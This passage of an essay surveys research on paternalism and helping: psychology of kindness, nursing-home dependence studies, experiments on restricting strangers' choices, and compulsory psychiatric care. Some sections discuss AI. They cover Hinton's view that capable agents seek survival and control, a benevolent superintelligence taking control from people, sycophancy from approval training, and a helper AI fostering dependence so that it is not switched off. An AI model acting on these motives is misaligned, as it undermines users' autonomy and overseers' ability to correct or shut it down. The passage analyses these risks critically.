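*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (Sotala, 2023) suggests that people are kind because the thought of others getting what they want is pleasant in itself. People constantly predict what others want, because they could not cooperate otherwise. Two people carrying a table, for example, usually know who should take which end without discussing it. Prediction alone isn't kindness, since a servant has to predict a despot's wishes to avoid punishment.

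Sotala gives the example of a friend who collects ball-jointed dolls. He has no interest in dolls, but he enjoys the thought of her finding a new one. If she lost interest in them, he would want to know, so that he could go on pleasing her. A helper like this cares about what people want and how they would like to get it. Such a helper would care directly about the old man's wish to stay at home, whereas the agent in the treatment example used a refusal only as evidence of what the person needed.

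Sotala is hopeful about AI because a system that follows instructions well must already be good at predicting what people want, so developers might only need to make it value people getting what they want. Some writers think that human kindness depends on the details of human evolution and would be hard to reproduce. Sotala agrees that evolution shaped the rules for when people feel kind, envious or afraid, but he thinks the motive itself is simpler than those rules. He concedes that people predict one another partly by using their own similar brains, which language models cannot do, though the models still seem to predict people decently.

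Sotala admits that caring people still misunderstand others. They also sometimes override a young child or a mentally ill person, expecting the person to be grateful later, and he thinks many of the rules for doing this vary between cultures. This exception could allow most of the problems described earlier. W. G. South, who regretted that Aboriginal parents could not see the benefit of losing their children, could have told himself that the children would thank him later. Sotala also warns that an AI might learn to care only about one person or group.

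Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, made a similar proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He doubts that people can dominate something cleverer than themselves. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts". "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants", he said (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*). He explained that a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, that her hormones reward her for nurturing it, and that she genuinely cares (Zhao, 2025).

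A baby has only limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at night, but it can't stop her from having it vaccinated. She decides what the crying means, and nobody objects, because a baby has no capacity to decide for itself. Maternal instincts might therefore keep a powerful AI from killing or neglecting people without giving it any reason to accept an adult's refusal. *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) quotes Hinton's remark that "you can't fire your mother". Hinton meant this as a point in favour of AI mothers, but the old man might find it alarming. Most mothers also expect their children to grow up, but if the AI always remained far cleverer than everyone else, people could stay children for good, which is what Tocqueville feared from a kindly state.

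Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, told the same conference that this was "the wrong way to frame it", ABC17 News reported, and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Boran objects that Hinton treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women, and she prefers governance and accountability to a machine that people have to trust. Boran also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who notes that maternal feeling depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. Even if a machine imitated caring, that would not guarantee how it behaved once its incentives changed.

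Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that developers should hard-wire simple guardrails, including "submission to humans" and "empathy", according to an article on illuminem. With submission built in, a person's refusal would at least carry some weight in itself. But that would not settle whether a household robot should submit to the father or to the daughter who bought it.

Hinton has since raised doubts that bear on his own proposal. In September 2026 he said that people might be safer if an AI's main concern were their well-being, but that current systems mainly aim to achieve whatever goal they have. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his view that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its mission required it. But Hinton added that if it were so much smarter than people, "a lot of the time it just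 will take control away from us", because that is how to get things done. This is close to a description of the agent whose only goal is to meet needs.

*KI als Mutter* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton still preferred an AI that acts like a mother to an obedient assistant when he spoke at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026. In 2025 he had argued that most AI mothers would keep their maternal instinct because they would not want people to die. By the time of the Tenerife talk, he was asking whether developers could make an AI stay protective if it could rewrite its own code, according to *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (EconoTimes, 2026). Even if they could, the AI would stay protective whether or not the people it protected wanted so much protection.

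### Sympathy and approval

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks human kindness comes from at least two motives, which can conflict. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, proposes that groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce several kinds of social reward. By "reward" he means a brain signal that makes whatever led up to it seem more attractive. "Sympathy reward" makes people feel good when their friends or people they admire seem happy, and bad when those people seem to suffer. "Approval reward" makes people feel good when those same friends or admired people think well of them, for example by crediting them for helping. This is a hypothesis, and the neuron groups it relies on are conjectural.

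Sympathy reward depends on how someone else seems to be doing, so helpers can end their own discomfort without ending the other person's suffering. The simplest way is to look away and think about something else. Byrnes lists other ways, such as seeing the person as an enemy, as unimportant or as not quite a person, or deciding that they are fine. Suppose the old man is now in the nursing home and begs to go home whenever his daughter visits. She could visit less often, or believe the staff when they say he cheers up as soon as she leaves.

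Some invented numbers illustrate how the two motives interact. Suppose the daughter would feel 5 points better if she no longer saw her father distressed. She could arrange for him to come home, which would end his distress but take away 3 points in time and worry, or she could visit less, which would spare her the sight of it and take away only 1. Helping is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to her and looking away is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so she would look away if sympathy were her only motive. She will help if other people's good opinion of her adds more than 2 points to helping, so her father may be helped partly because she wants the neighbours' approval. Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. His answer includes approval reward, love, and the way anxiety can hold people's attention against their will.

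Sympathy can also give people some motive to treat others against their wishes, such as by slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, stopping someone's struggle even if he finds meaning in it, or, in the past, giving unhappy people lobotomies. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually outweighs this motive, because people don't want others to think they would do such things.

The history of lobotomy suggests that this restraint is not very reliable. The Portuguese neurologist António Egas Moniz received a Nobel Prize in 1949 for developing the operation. Doctors who performed it could expect their colleagues' admiration, and their patients' opinion counted for much less. The officials who removed children also had many colleagues who approved. If Byrnes is right, the wish for approval holds helpers back only when the people whose opinion they value disapprove of overriding anyone's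 wishes.

Byrnes also discusses a pattern that a blogger called Jai jokingly named the Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics. People tend to blame someone who gets involved with a problem and solves only part of it, even if others did nothing. But they forgive a helper who visibly gave everything and wept at not being able to do more. Byrnes attributes this to people using such behaviour to judge whether someone would be a good friend. A helper can therefore earn more credit for looking devoted than for doing good. A carer who dresses the old man in two minutes looks kinder than one who stands by for ten while he struggles with his buttons, although the second carer may be doing more to keep him independent.

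His account fits many familiar facts, but that is weak support because he built it to explain them. It could be wrong about the hypothalamus and still right that wanting someone to be well is different from wanting credit for it. Experiments can test that distinction without resolving any questions about neurons.

### Professions that need clients

An institution may depend on being needed even if nobody who works there cares about status. Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, and John McKnight, an American community organiser, both made this argument in *Disabling Professions*, a collection of essays published in 1977. Illich thought that doctors, teachers, social workers and others had gained the power to decide what people need as well as supply it. He thought people then stopped trusting themselves to do things they had once done for one another.

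McKnight started from the economy. A growing share of workers earned their living from services, so the economy required a growing supply of needs for them to serve. He thought that talk of care hid this, even from the carers. In his account, a profession turns a person into a client in several steps:

- It defines a need as something missing.
- It locates what is missing in the client, rather than in the client's neighbourhood or income.
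- It presents its own service as the remedy.
- It describes the problem and the remedy in language that the client cannot follow.
- It decides whether the remedy has worked.

By the last step, the client contributes only the need. Lewis had the same worry about treating offenders, since only the people treating them could say when they were cured. But in McKnight's account, helpers can make clients dependent without being cruel, or even mistaken about any one client, just by noticing needs they can serve and overlooking what people could do without them.

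The essays support this point with more argument than measurement. Better evidence comes from health economics. Jonathan Gruber and Maria Owings studied American obstetricians in a 1996 paper on financial incentives and caesarean sections. The US fertility rate fell by 13.5% between 1970 and 1982, which left obstetricians with fewer births to attend. Caesareans paid better than ordinary deliveries, and their use grew more in states where fertility fell further. Gruber and Owings concluded that lost income had led doctors to perform more caesareans, though this accounted for only part of the national increase. The doctors need not have lied, because a small financial interest may be enough to change a sincere judgement in a doubtful case.

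Professions don't always behave as McKnight's argument would predict. Dentists have long supported adding fluoride to drinking water, which prevents much of the decay they are paid to treat, and doctors promote vaccines against diseases they would otherwise treat. Professional standards and pride in good work evidently influence them too. Funding also affects how a service behaves. Canada paid residential schools a grant for each student, which gave principals a reason to admit sick children that a fixed budget would not have given them.

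### Generosity and status

The claim that helpers seek status can conflate three ideas: helping may earn status whether or not the helper wants it, some helpers may help because they want status, and help may make people dependent even if nobody intended it to. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Charlie Hardy and Mark Van Vugt tested the link between generosity and status in three experiments, reported in their 2006 paper *Nice Guys Finish First*. Participants played games in small groups, where each could keep some money or contribute it to the group. Contributing helped everyone else at the contributor's expense. The most generous members ended up with the highest status in their groups, and others most often preferred them as partners. In one experiment, people gave more when the group could see what each person gave. In another, giving earned more status when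 it cost the giver more.

Robb Willer found much the same in *Groups Reward Individual Sacrifice* (2009). People who contributed more to a group gained more respect and influence, and other members cooperated with them more and gave them more valuable gifts. These rewards then led people to contribute more. So at least two sets of experiments support the claim that generosity earns status, though both relied on small groups and artificial tasks. Outside such experiments, a daughter who has looked after her father for ten years may get very little admiration for it.

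It is harder to show that people help in order to gain status. Hardy and Van Vugt's participants gave more in public, which suggests that they cared what others thought. But they may have wanted to avoid looking stingy rather than to look important. Giving more in public also doesn't show that a person's kindness is false, because the same person may have given a good deal in private.

Status-seeking of this kind can be harmless, or even useful. If a man gives blood to be admired, the patient still gets the blood. It becomes a problem when the helper's standing depends on the other person's weakness. Daniel Gilbert and David Silvera studied such a case in *Overhelping* (1996). When someone succeeds with a lot of help, observers may credit the help and conclude that the person isn't very able. Gilbert and Silvera found that participants who had a reason to spoil an observer's impression of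 a performer used help to do so. People therefore understand that help can make someone look incompetent and can exploit this, but the study didn't measure how often they do so when no experimenter has given them a reason.

Arie Nadler, an Israeli social psychologist, distinguished "dependency-oriented" help, which supplies the whole solution, from "autonomy-oriented" help, which gives people the means to solve the problem themselves. The daughter gives the first kind if she does her father's banking every month, and the second if she prints the instructions in large type and sits beside him while he tries. He may thank her every month for doing the banking, but only once for teaching him to do it. After that he may forget that he ever needed help.

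In *Defensive Helping* (2009), Nadler, Gal Harpaz-Gorodeisky and Yael Ben-David found that people who identified strongly with their own group tended to offer more help to another group when its achievements threatened their own group's standing. Help that kept the other group dependent could restore the difference in status while looking generous. This is the most direct evidence here that some helpers use help to keep their higher status. But it concerns rivalry between groups, and the daughter isn't competing with her father. The result is therefore weak evidence about her, though it may be more relevant to how a majority treats a minority or a rich country treats a poor one.

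*Intergroup Helping as Status Relations*, a 2006 paper by Nadler and Samer Halabi, found that members of a lower-status group were less willing to accept dependency-oriented help from a higher-status group when the difference in status seemed open to change. Someone may therefore refuse help because of what accepting it would imply about him, and a helper who treats the refusal purely as evidence of need will misread it. The old man may turn down a carer but accept a second handrail, although both would make him safer, because he can use the handrail without feeling that anyone is in charge of him.

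### Dependence that nobody intended

Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer tested whether help can make people less capable. In *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982), they randomly assigned 72 residents to three groups and measured how well they could complete a simple jigsaw puzzle. In practice sessions, staff physically helped one group with the puzzle and only encouraged another, while the third group had no sessions. When the residents tried the puzzle again on their own, those who had been helped did worse than before, while those who had only been encouraged improved.

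Avorn and Langer assigned the groups at random, so the result can't be explained by frailer residents attracting more help, an obvious objection to most observations in nursing homes. The helped residents may have had less practice, or they may have taken the help as a sign that they couldn't manage. The result doesn't depend on the helpers wanting anything for themselves. But this was one small trial with a jigsaw puzzle, and losing speed at a puzzle is very different from losing the ability to dress. The encouraged group also received attention, so the trial does not suggest that staff should leave people alone.

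The German psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues sat in nursing homes on ordinary days and recorded, moment by moment, what residents did and how staff responded. Staff usually helped at once when a resident acted dependently while washing, dressing or eating, but mostly didn't respond when a resident did these things independently. Baltes called these patterns the "dependency-support script" and the "independence-ignore script". She and Hans-Werner Wahl later found that support for dependence was also common when older people received care in their own homes.

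A resident who waits to be dressed gets ten minutes of company that he would miss if he buttoned his own shirt. Baltes therefore thought that dependence could be a way for lonely people to get attention in a place that offered few other ways to get it, and not only a form of helplessness. Staff could encourage this dependence without wanting to, because they had good reasons to step in. They were short of time, and it is quicker to dress someone than to watch him do it. They may also have thought that this was what a caring person does.

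Residents who needed more help would naturally receive more, so observation alone could not show that the staff's responses caused the dependence. In a 1994 study, Baltes, Eva-Maria Neumann and Susan Zank tested this by training nursing-home staff to notice and support independent behaviour. The trained staff did so more often, and their residents began to do more for themselves. This supports Avorn and Langer's conclusion with a different method and with tasks that matter in daily life. Together, the two studies make a good case that well-meant help can reduce what people do for themselves, and that some of the loss is reversible.

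How much dependence is worth reversing varies from person to person. An old man who takes forty minutes to dress himself and is then too tired to go outside may sensibly prefer to let someone else do the buttons and save his strength for tending his tomatoes. Depending on others for one activity can leave him more autonomy in the rest of his life. His daughter would have to ask him which activities he wants to keep doing himself.

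### Helpers that are machines

The finding about unintended dependence seems the most likely to apply to machines, because it is mostly about what happens to the person receiving help. A man who no longer does his own banking will get worse at it whether his daughter or a computer program has taken over. But if residents did worse because a human helper seemed to doubt them, a machine might do less damage, since people may care less if it seems to doubt them. Software could also repeat the pattern Baltes observed by responding whenever someone asks for help and doing nothing when they manage alone.

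People may also come to respect and rely on a machine that is consistently generous. That would give the machine influence, but it would not show that the machine wanted it. The experiments on status are evidence about human motives, which evolved among people who had to choose friends and allies. A machine has no such history, so it would have to acquire a motive like this in training. Developers can unintentionally instill something similar by rewarding a system for earning users' approval. This is one cause of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or useful.

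Deliberately copying human social rewards in an AI system would also carry risks. According to Byrnes, people feel less sympathy for those who seem unimportant to them. A system much more capable than any human might have little reason to find people important, and it could satisfy a crude sympathy reward by ignoring those who suffer. Its designers might turn off hostility, which Byrnes treats as a separate source of reward, but they would still have to prevent the system from ignoring suffering.

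A machine could also make itself indispensable without seeking status. Suppose its only goal is to meet people's needs, and it predicts that it will meet more of them if it keeps running. People who cannot cope without it are less likely to switch it off, so their dependence helps it reach its goal. This applies Hinton's argument about control to a helper. These experiments do not test this argument, because their human helpers had no comparable reason to fear replacement. Williamson's robots became similarly indispensable by taking over every task that might hurt someone.

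Designers could make such a strategy less rewarding by changing what they measure. If they count the tasks the machine completes for the old man, it scores highest when he can do nothing for himself. Avorn and Langer measured what residents could do after the helper stopped helping, and designers could likewise check occasionally whether he can still pay a bill by himself. They would need his agreement, since he may prefer not to handle bills at all.

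## Experiments on restricting other people's choices

A helper who likes to be needed may take decisions away from people because she enjoys being in charge, while another may do it only because she thinks it helps. These motives are hard to tell apart in a family because, for example, a daughter has to live with whatever her father decides. Economists have tried to separate them by letting people control a stranger's choice when they have nothing to gain by doing so.

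### Deciding what a stranger may choose

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, had 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne decide which payments a later participant could choose from. Each of these deciders saw menus of three options. An option combined a payment on the day with a payment six months later, and the more a chooser took at once, the less he received altogether. The decider could leave all three options on the menu or remove one or two. This is one of the menus, with the share of deciders who withheld each option:

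| Option | Paid today | Paid in six months | Withheld by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | 5% |
| Middle | €2 | €9 | 15% |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | 31% |

Deciders who disapproved of an option could leave it available and advise against it, either by writing the chooser a message or by marking the option with a red asterisk to show that a previous participant advised against it. Those who removed an option apparently thought advice was not enough. They also could not have been trying to spare the chooser effort or temptation, because he ranked all three options without knowing which were available. Since the chooser knew exactly what each option paid, removing one for his own good was hard paternalism.

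Across four menus, deciders removed the least patient option 33% of the time, and they removed options more often when impatience cost the chooser more. About 45% of deciders consistently imposed some minimum of patience, while 38% never removed anything. One decider who never removed an option wrote, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion."

When deciders restricted the menu, they said the smaller menu was better for the chooser in 65% of cases and worse in 26%. By Dworkin's definition, the restrictions in that 26% were not paternalism, because the decider did not believe they would benefit the chooser. Some of these deciders may have been careless.

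Ambuehl and colleagues also tested whether deciders enjoyed having control. In one version, every payment arrived the same day, partly in euros and partly in an invented currency whose value only the chooser knew. Deciders who liked interfering could still remove options, but they had no grounds for disapproving of the chooser's tastes. The share of rounds in which deciders restricted the menu and called it helpful fell from 26% to 12%. In another version, the experimenters removed the least patient option themselves. Deciders who wanted to interfere and only needed an excuse should then have removed the middle option more often, but there was no evidence that they did.

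This makes it unlikely that the deciders in the experiment were motivated mainly by enjoyment of control. This is weaker evidence about carers, because a decider has little to enjoy in controlling an anonymous stranger, who cannot thank her, admire her or come to depend on her.

### Shared mistakes or shared ideals

Deciders' restrictions stayed at least as strict when the experimenters delayed every payment by a week, so that no option offered money at once. People often defend restrictions like these by saying that immediate money tempts people into choices they later regret. If deciders had been worried about this, they should have relaxed under the delay. They did choose more patiently for themselves, taking €0.31 less at the earlier date, and they expected choosers to become more patient too. They seem to have disapproved of impatience itself, whether or not temptation caused it.

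They did not ignore what choosers wanted. When a chooser described himself as impatient and often sorry about it, deciders allowed him about €0.31 less early money than a chooser who was impatient and happy that way. Usually, though, they knew nothing about the chooser and had to guess what was good for him. Ambuehl and colleagues compared two ways they might have done this:

- A decider may assume that others make the mistakes she makes. If she always spends her wages too soon and wishes she didn't, she will want to stop other people doing the same.
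- A decider may assume that others share her ideals, or ought to. If she saves every month and thinks this is right, she will want other people to save.

To test these ideas, let *c* be how patiently someone chooses, *u* how patient they think they ought to be, and *m* how far they fall short, so that *c* = *u* − *m*. (This *c* is not the cost of overriding someone in the earlier test.) People who choose patiently probably have a high *u* and a low *m*. Patient deciders should therefore restrict others less if they project their own mistakes, because they will see little to protect others from, and more if they project their ideals. The argument would fail if the people with the highest ideals also fell furthest short of them.

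Among deciders who ever removed an option, the most patient allowed choosers about €1.04 less early money than the least patient did, when the largest possible difference was €5. The experimenters had measured the deciders' patience online several days earlier, with questions in a different format, so deciders could not easily have copied their own answers. The experimenters did not vary the deciders' patience, so the result is a correlation.

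Patient deciders were no more likely than impatient ones to restrict people at all. When everyone had to pick a single option for the chooser, even the deciders who never restricted anyone tended to follow their own tastes. They had much the same kind of opinion about what was good for other people as the deciders who did restrict them, but they did not think it entitled them to remove the alternatives. Likewise, the old man's daughter could keep believing that he needs the nursing home and still not move him there.

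### Misjudging what others would choose

People also tend to think that others would choose as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. The least patient deciders expected choosers to take about €1.30 more right away than the most patient deciders expected. The effect particularly misled the patient deciders, who set strict limits believing that few people would want to exceed them.

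Patient and impatient deciders expected their limits to affect about the same share of choosers, nearly 10% on average, but the patient deciders' limits affected more people. Among deciders who set limits, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people they were constraining, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. Telling deciders how people chose did not remove the bias.

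The deciders also seem to have overestimated how common impatient choices were. When people from the same pool could choose freely, 78% of their choices were the most patient option and only 8% the least patient. Deciders had guessed 19% for the least patient option, although people tend to spread such guesses too evenly across the options. Removing that option therefore affected only the few choosers who wanted the money early.

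If the daughter is very cautious, she may assume that nearly every old person would choose safety if they thought about it. She will then see her father's refusal as a rare lapse, though such refusals may be quite common. In the earlier test, she will have underestimated *p*, the chance that he chooses well, before anyone asks how good her own judgement is.

The experiment cannot show whether the deciders judged well. A student who takes €4 today and gives up €9 overall may be foolish or have a bill to pay. Ambuehl and colleagues take no position on whether the restrictions made choosers better off.

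### When the mistake is certain

In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) removed this uncertainty by telling deciders what the other person would want if he knew the facts. They recruited more than 14,000 Americans, using quotas to make the sample resemble the adult population. They matched each decider with an online worker who was about to choose between a certain $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The worker preferred the gamble because he had the odds wrong, and would have preferred the $4 if he had known them.

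Some deciders could take away the worker's choice and give him the $4. Others could tell him the true odds and let him choose. He would end up with $4 either way. In the first study, with 8,004 people, about 32% of those who could take the choice away did so, whereas about 87% of those who could tell him the odds did. It made little difference whether he had miscalculated or someone had given him false information. Republicans behaved much like other participants.

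Deciders who could take away the worker's choice could not inform him, so the roughly two-thirds who did not intervene knowingly let him make a mistake. Even a soft paternalist could have intervened, as Mill would to stop a man from crossing a damaged bridge when there is no time to warn him. But the worker, unlike the man at the bridge, stood to lose only a few dollars, and people might be much readier to intervene if more were at stake.

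A second study, with 6,033 people, repeated the comparison and found similar rates, 35.4% and 82.5%. It also included a group who had to pick an option for the worker, and 69.8% of them picked the $4. Bartling and colleagues used these three figures to estimate how many people hold each of several views:

- 35.4% think the worker is better off with the $4 and would take away his choice to give it to him.
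- 34.4% (69.8 − 35.4) agree that he is better off with the $4 but would not take away his choice.
- 17.5% (100 − 82.5) would not even tell him the odds, apparently because they think the gamble is better for him.
- 12.7% (82.5 − 69.8) would tell him the odds although they think the gamble is better for him.

Each person made only one decision, so these shares come from comparing groups and depend on people acting consistently with their views. Some of the 17.5% may not have paid much attention. If the estimates are roughly right, about 47% of Americans (34.4 + 12.7) care about a stranger's freedom to choose as well as how things turn out for him. The other 53% seem to care only about the outcome, at least when a few dollars are at stake.

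### Informing people or deciding for them

Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, let some deciders both inform the chooser and impose an option on him. The options were a guaranteed €15 and a lottery with an 80% chance of paying €20 and otherwise nothing. In a first experiment with 300 students, deciders interfered less when the chooser saw more sample draws from the lottery. In a second with 600 students in Cologne and Maastricht, 22% of deciders imposed an option when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, and about 8% did so when he knew them.

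Most deciders also told the chooser the odds he lacked. About 80% did so when this was all they could do, much as in the American study, and 81% did so when they could also impose an option, so the extra power did not lead most people to withhold the odds. But 13 of the 54 who withheld them also imposed an option (24%), compared with 15 of the 236 who told him (6%). Grossmann estimates that about 3% of people withhold information in a way that gives them a reason to take over, a tactic that a controlling relative might also use. This estimate comes from an exploratory analysis of only 28 people who imposed an option.

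In another part of the experiment, deciders learned what an uninformed chooser would have wanted if he had known the odds. Those who imposed an option took this into account, but did not simply follow it. Grossmann modelled the value a decider places on an option as

*φ* × (whether she would want it) + (1 − *φ*) × (whether he would want it)

A decider who cared only about the chooser's wishes would have a *φ* of 0. The estimate was 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), so deciders gave substantial weight to their own taste even when they knew the chooser's.

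Projection did not explain everything the deciders did, however. When decider and chooser both preferred the €15, 43 of the 54 deciders who imposed an option imposed the €15. When both preferred the lottery, only 12 of 23 imposed the lottery. The other 11 gave the chooser a safe payment that neither of them would have picked. The numbers are small, but the difference is statistically significant. One explanation is that a person who imposes a lottery feels responsible if it pays nothing.

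A similar fear could affect the old man's daughter. She might know that he wants to stay at home, and want the same for herself at 84, yet still choose the nursing home for him because she would blame herself if he fell.

### Help that people would not want for themselves

If a homeless person asks for a few dollars to buy lunch, you could give them the money or half of your sandwich. Behavioral Scientist's *The Paradox of Helping* suggests you might choose differently if a friend asked, because you would trust the friend to spend the money on lunch. Schroeder, Waytz and Epley (2017) ran nine experiments on this difference in *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself*.

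In the first, 100 Americans divided a 25-cent bonus among themselves, a charity that gives cash to poor people in Kenya and Uganda, and the Red Cross, which they were asked to think of as giving goods. People who rated the recipients as more capable of planning and self-control gave relatively more to the cash charity (a correlation of 0.27). Participants also rated themselves as more capable than the recipients, by 0.67 standard deviations, and expected to spend the same cash more wisely than the recipients would, by 0.73 standard deviations.

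A second experiment, with 202 people, varied how capable the recipients seemed without changing the facts. Some participants read that 14% of people in an unnamed country were illiterate, and others that 86% were literate. Those given the literacy figure favoured the cash charity by 2 cents on average, while those given the illiteracy figure favoured the Red Cross by 1 cent. Both the effect and the sum involved were very small. Descriptions of greater need made people give more in total, but did not significantly change which charity they favoured. So participants' willingness to let recipients decide what to buy depended more on how competent the recipients seemed than on how needy they seemed.

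Later experiments found that people expected restrictive help to work better for other adults than for themselves. This difference shrank a little the day after Thanksgiving, when many Americans had just overeaten and been reminded of their own weakness. People asked that day had more confidence that restrictive policies against obesity would work for them than people asked the day before the holiday.

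In the last experiment, participants judged people to be less mentally able if they received restrictive help. This could make paternalism reinforce itself. If a carer starts to manage an old man's money, the neighbours may conclude that he cannot manage it himself, and will then see less reason to object when the carer takes over something else.

### From small payments to doctors and parents

Removing €4 from a stranger's menu is a much smaller intervention than moving someone's father out of his house. To test whether the laboratory choices were related to views on real policies, Ambuehl and colleagues asked 403 participants in Germany about Swiss taxes on alcohol, tobacco and sugary drinks, which they would not have to pay, and about limits on expensive short-term loans in Germany. People who had set stricter limits in the laboratory supported these policies more. On a scale from −2 to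 2, support was about 0.11 points higher for each extra euro of strictness. The link is modest, so many people must have been strict in one setting and lenient in the other.

Participants' habits also fitted the idea that people project their ideals. Smokers supported the tobacco tax 0.88 points less than non-smokers did, and frequent binge drinkers were less supportive of the alcohol tax. Conly argued that smokers typically wish they had never started. If they wanted to save others from that mistake, they should have favoured the tax more. But smokers may oppose it because they know how much smokers value a cigarette, which non-smokers can only guess. In a further survey, of Americans, the same pattern appeared for alcohol taxes and compulsory retirement saving, but not clearly for sugary drinks or loans.

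Opinions about a foreign tax have no consequences for the people who give them, so they are still weak evidence of what a doctor or an official would do at work. Doctors have training and guidelines, and they see what happens to some of their patients. This might correct their tendency to project, or it might only make them more confident. Ambuehl and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers steer clients towards the investments they choose for themselves, which suggests that professional experience does not always correct this tendency. They hope to see similar experiments with doctors and policymakers. Bartling and colleagues note that people may also reason differently as parents, and that attitudes may vary between cultures. The deciders in these experiments came mainly from Germany, the Netherlands and the United States.

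The exact rates probably won't carry over to other settings, because they vary even within one laboratory. In Grossmann's second experiment, 31% of deciders imposed an option on a chooser who had an even chance of knowing the odds, compared with 22% when the chooser certainly didn't know them. This is puzzling, and Grossmann can only speculate about the reason. We can be more confident that people interfere less with someone who knows what he is choosing, since this result appeared in both experiments.

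None of the choosers could refuse. Deciders removed an option before an anonymous stranger had asked for it, and they never had to hear him object. The daughter has heard her father say no many times. His refusals might stop her, or she might treat them as further proof that he doesn't understand. The experimenters also did not ask the people who had to wait for their money whether they were glad of it six months later.

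## Trials and natural experiments of compulsory care

The choosers in these experiments stood to lose a few euros. Doctors, courts and child-protection workers restrict people who may lose their jobs, homes or children. Case files should contain evidence on whether compulsion does any good, but simply comparing people who underwent it with people who didn't can easily give the wrong answer.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

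If people admitted to hospital against their will were already more ill than those sent home, comparing their death rates mixes the effect of forced admission with the effect of being more ill. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 very ill people against their will and sends home 1,000 who are less ill. Over the next year, 30 of those admitted and 10 of those sent home die. The death rate is three times as high in the admitted group, but if 40 of them would have died at home, admission saved ten lives.

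Many published findings are hard to interpret for this reason. Psychiatric News' *Patients Treated Involuntarily Following Onset of Psychosis or Mania Have Lower Functioning* (2026) reports that nearly a third of people treated for a first episode of either illness enter treatment involuntarily, and that these patients function less well five years later. Compulsion may have harmed them, or they may have been more ill to begin with. *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care*, a Swedish study, reviewed earlier research and found that most of it had selection bias, small samples or no comparison groups. Most studies found a higher risk of suicide after compulsory care, but a few found a lower risk or no clear difference.

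Researchers can compare patients of the same age with the same diagnosis, but doctors notice things they don't record, such as whether someone who talks about suicide seems to mean it. A randomised trial would solve this problem because random assignment would make the groups alike even in ways nobody had recorded, but it would be unethical to decide at random whom to lock up.

### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

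Sometimes chance divides patients into similar groups, much as a trial would, without a researcher arranging it. Suppose two doctors share a shift, and each patient sees whichever one is free. The first doctor admits nearly everybody, while the second often sends people home. Their patients will be alike on average, but more of the first doctor's will end up in hospital. If the first doctor's patients later do better or worse than the second's, the extra admissions are the likely reason. The economist Jeffrey Kling pioneered this method in 2006, and researchers have since used it to study prison sentences, bail and disability benefits.

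Here is an invented example. Each doctor sees 1,000 patients. The lenient one admits 640, of whom and the rest 4 die in all, while the strict one admits 930 and 7 of the 1,000 die. Both doctors would have admitted the 640 most worrying patients and released the 70 least worrying, so those patients fare the same whichever doctor they see. The 3 extra deaths must have occurred among the other 290, whose treatment depended on the doctor. Admission therefore raised their risk of death by 3/290, or about 1 percentage point. In general,

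effect of compulsion = (difference in outcomes) ÷ (difference in the share of people compelled)

The 290 are judgement-call cases, in which some doctors would intervene and others would not. Nobody can tell which patients they are, because each patient sees only one doctor. The method estimates the average effect of intervening on these patients, but not on the other 710.

It depends on four conditions:

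- Strict decision-makers really do compel more people than lenient ones.
- Chance determines which decision-maker a person gets.
- Decision-makers affect what happens later only through the decision to compel.
- A stricter decision-maker would compel everyone whom a more lenient one would.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) illustrates the last condition with judges: if one judge would release a defendant, any judge who is more lenient on average would too. Real decision-makers are unlikely to follow this pattern strictly. A doctor who admits few people overall might still admit quiet, withdrawn patients whom a stricter colleague would send home. Researchers can usually still estimate an average effect if the condition holds only on average.

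### Involuntary hospitalisation around Pittsburgh

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) applied the method to psychiatric admissions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A worried relative can call a public hotline, and if an official judges the report serious enough, police take the person to an emergency department. A doctor then decides whether mental illness makes the person a danger to themselves or others. If so, the hospital can hold them for up to five days, by force if necessary. A court can extend the stay to 20 days, and sometimes much longer.

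Compulsory care is only partly paternalistic. Mill had no objection to restraining people who threaten others, so admission to prevent an assault needs a different justification from admission to prevent a suicide. The legal test is also danger rather than capacity to decide, so a doctor may admit someone who fully understands the decision.

Emanuel and colleagues studied 16,630 people aged 18 to 64 whom doctors assessed for the first time between 2014 and 2023. The doctors admitted 78% of them, but they varied a great deal. After allowing for hospital and shift, doctors near the lenient end admitted 64% of their patients and doctors near the strict end admitted 93%. One doctor admitted only 11%, while 46 admitted everybody. About 43% of the patients were judgement-call cases. This is how they fared in the three months after the assessment:

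| Outcome | If released | If admitted | Difference (approximate 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% | 2.6 points (0.4 to 4.8) |
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.0 point (0.2 to 1.8) |

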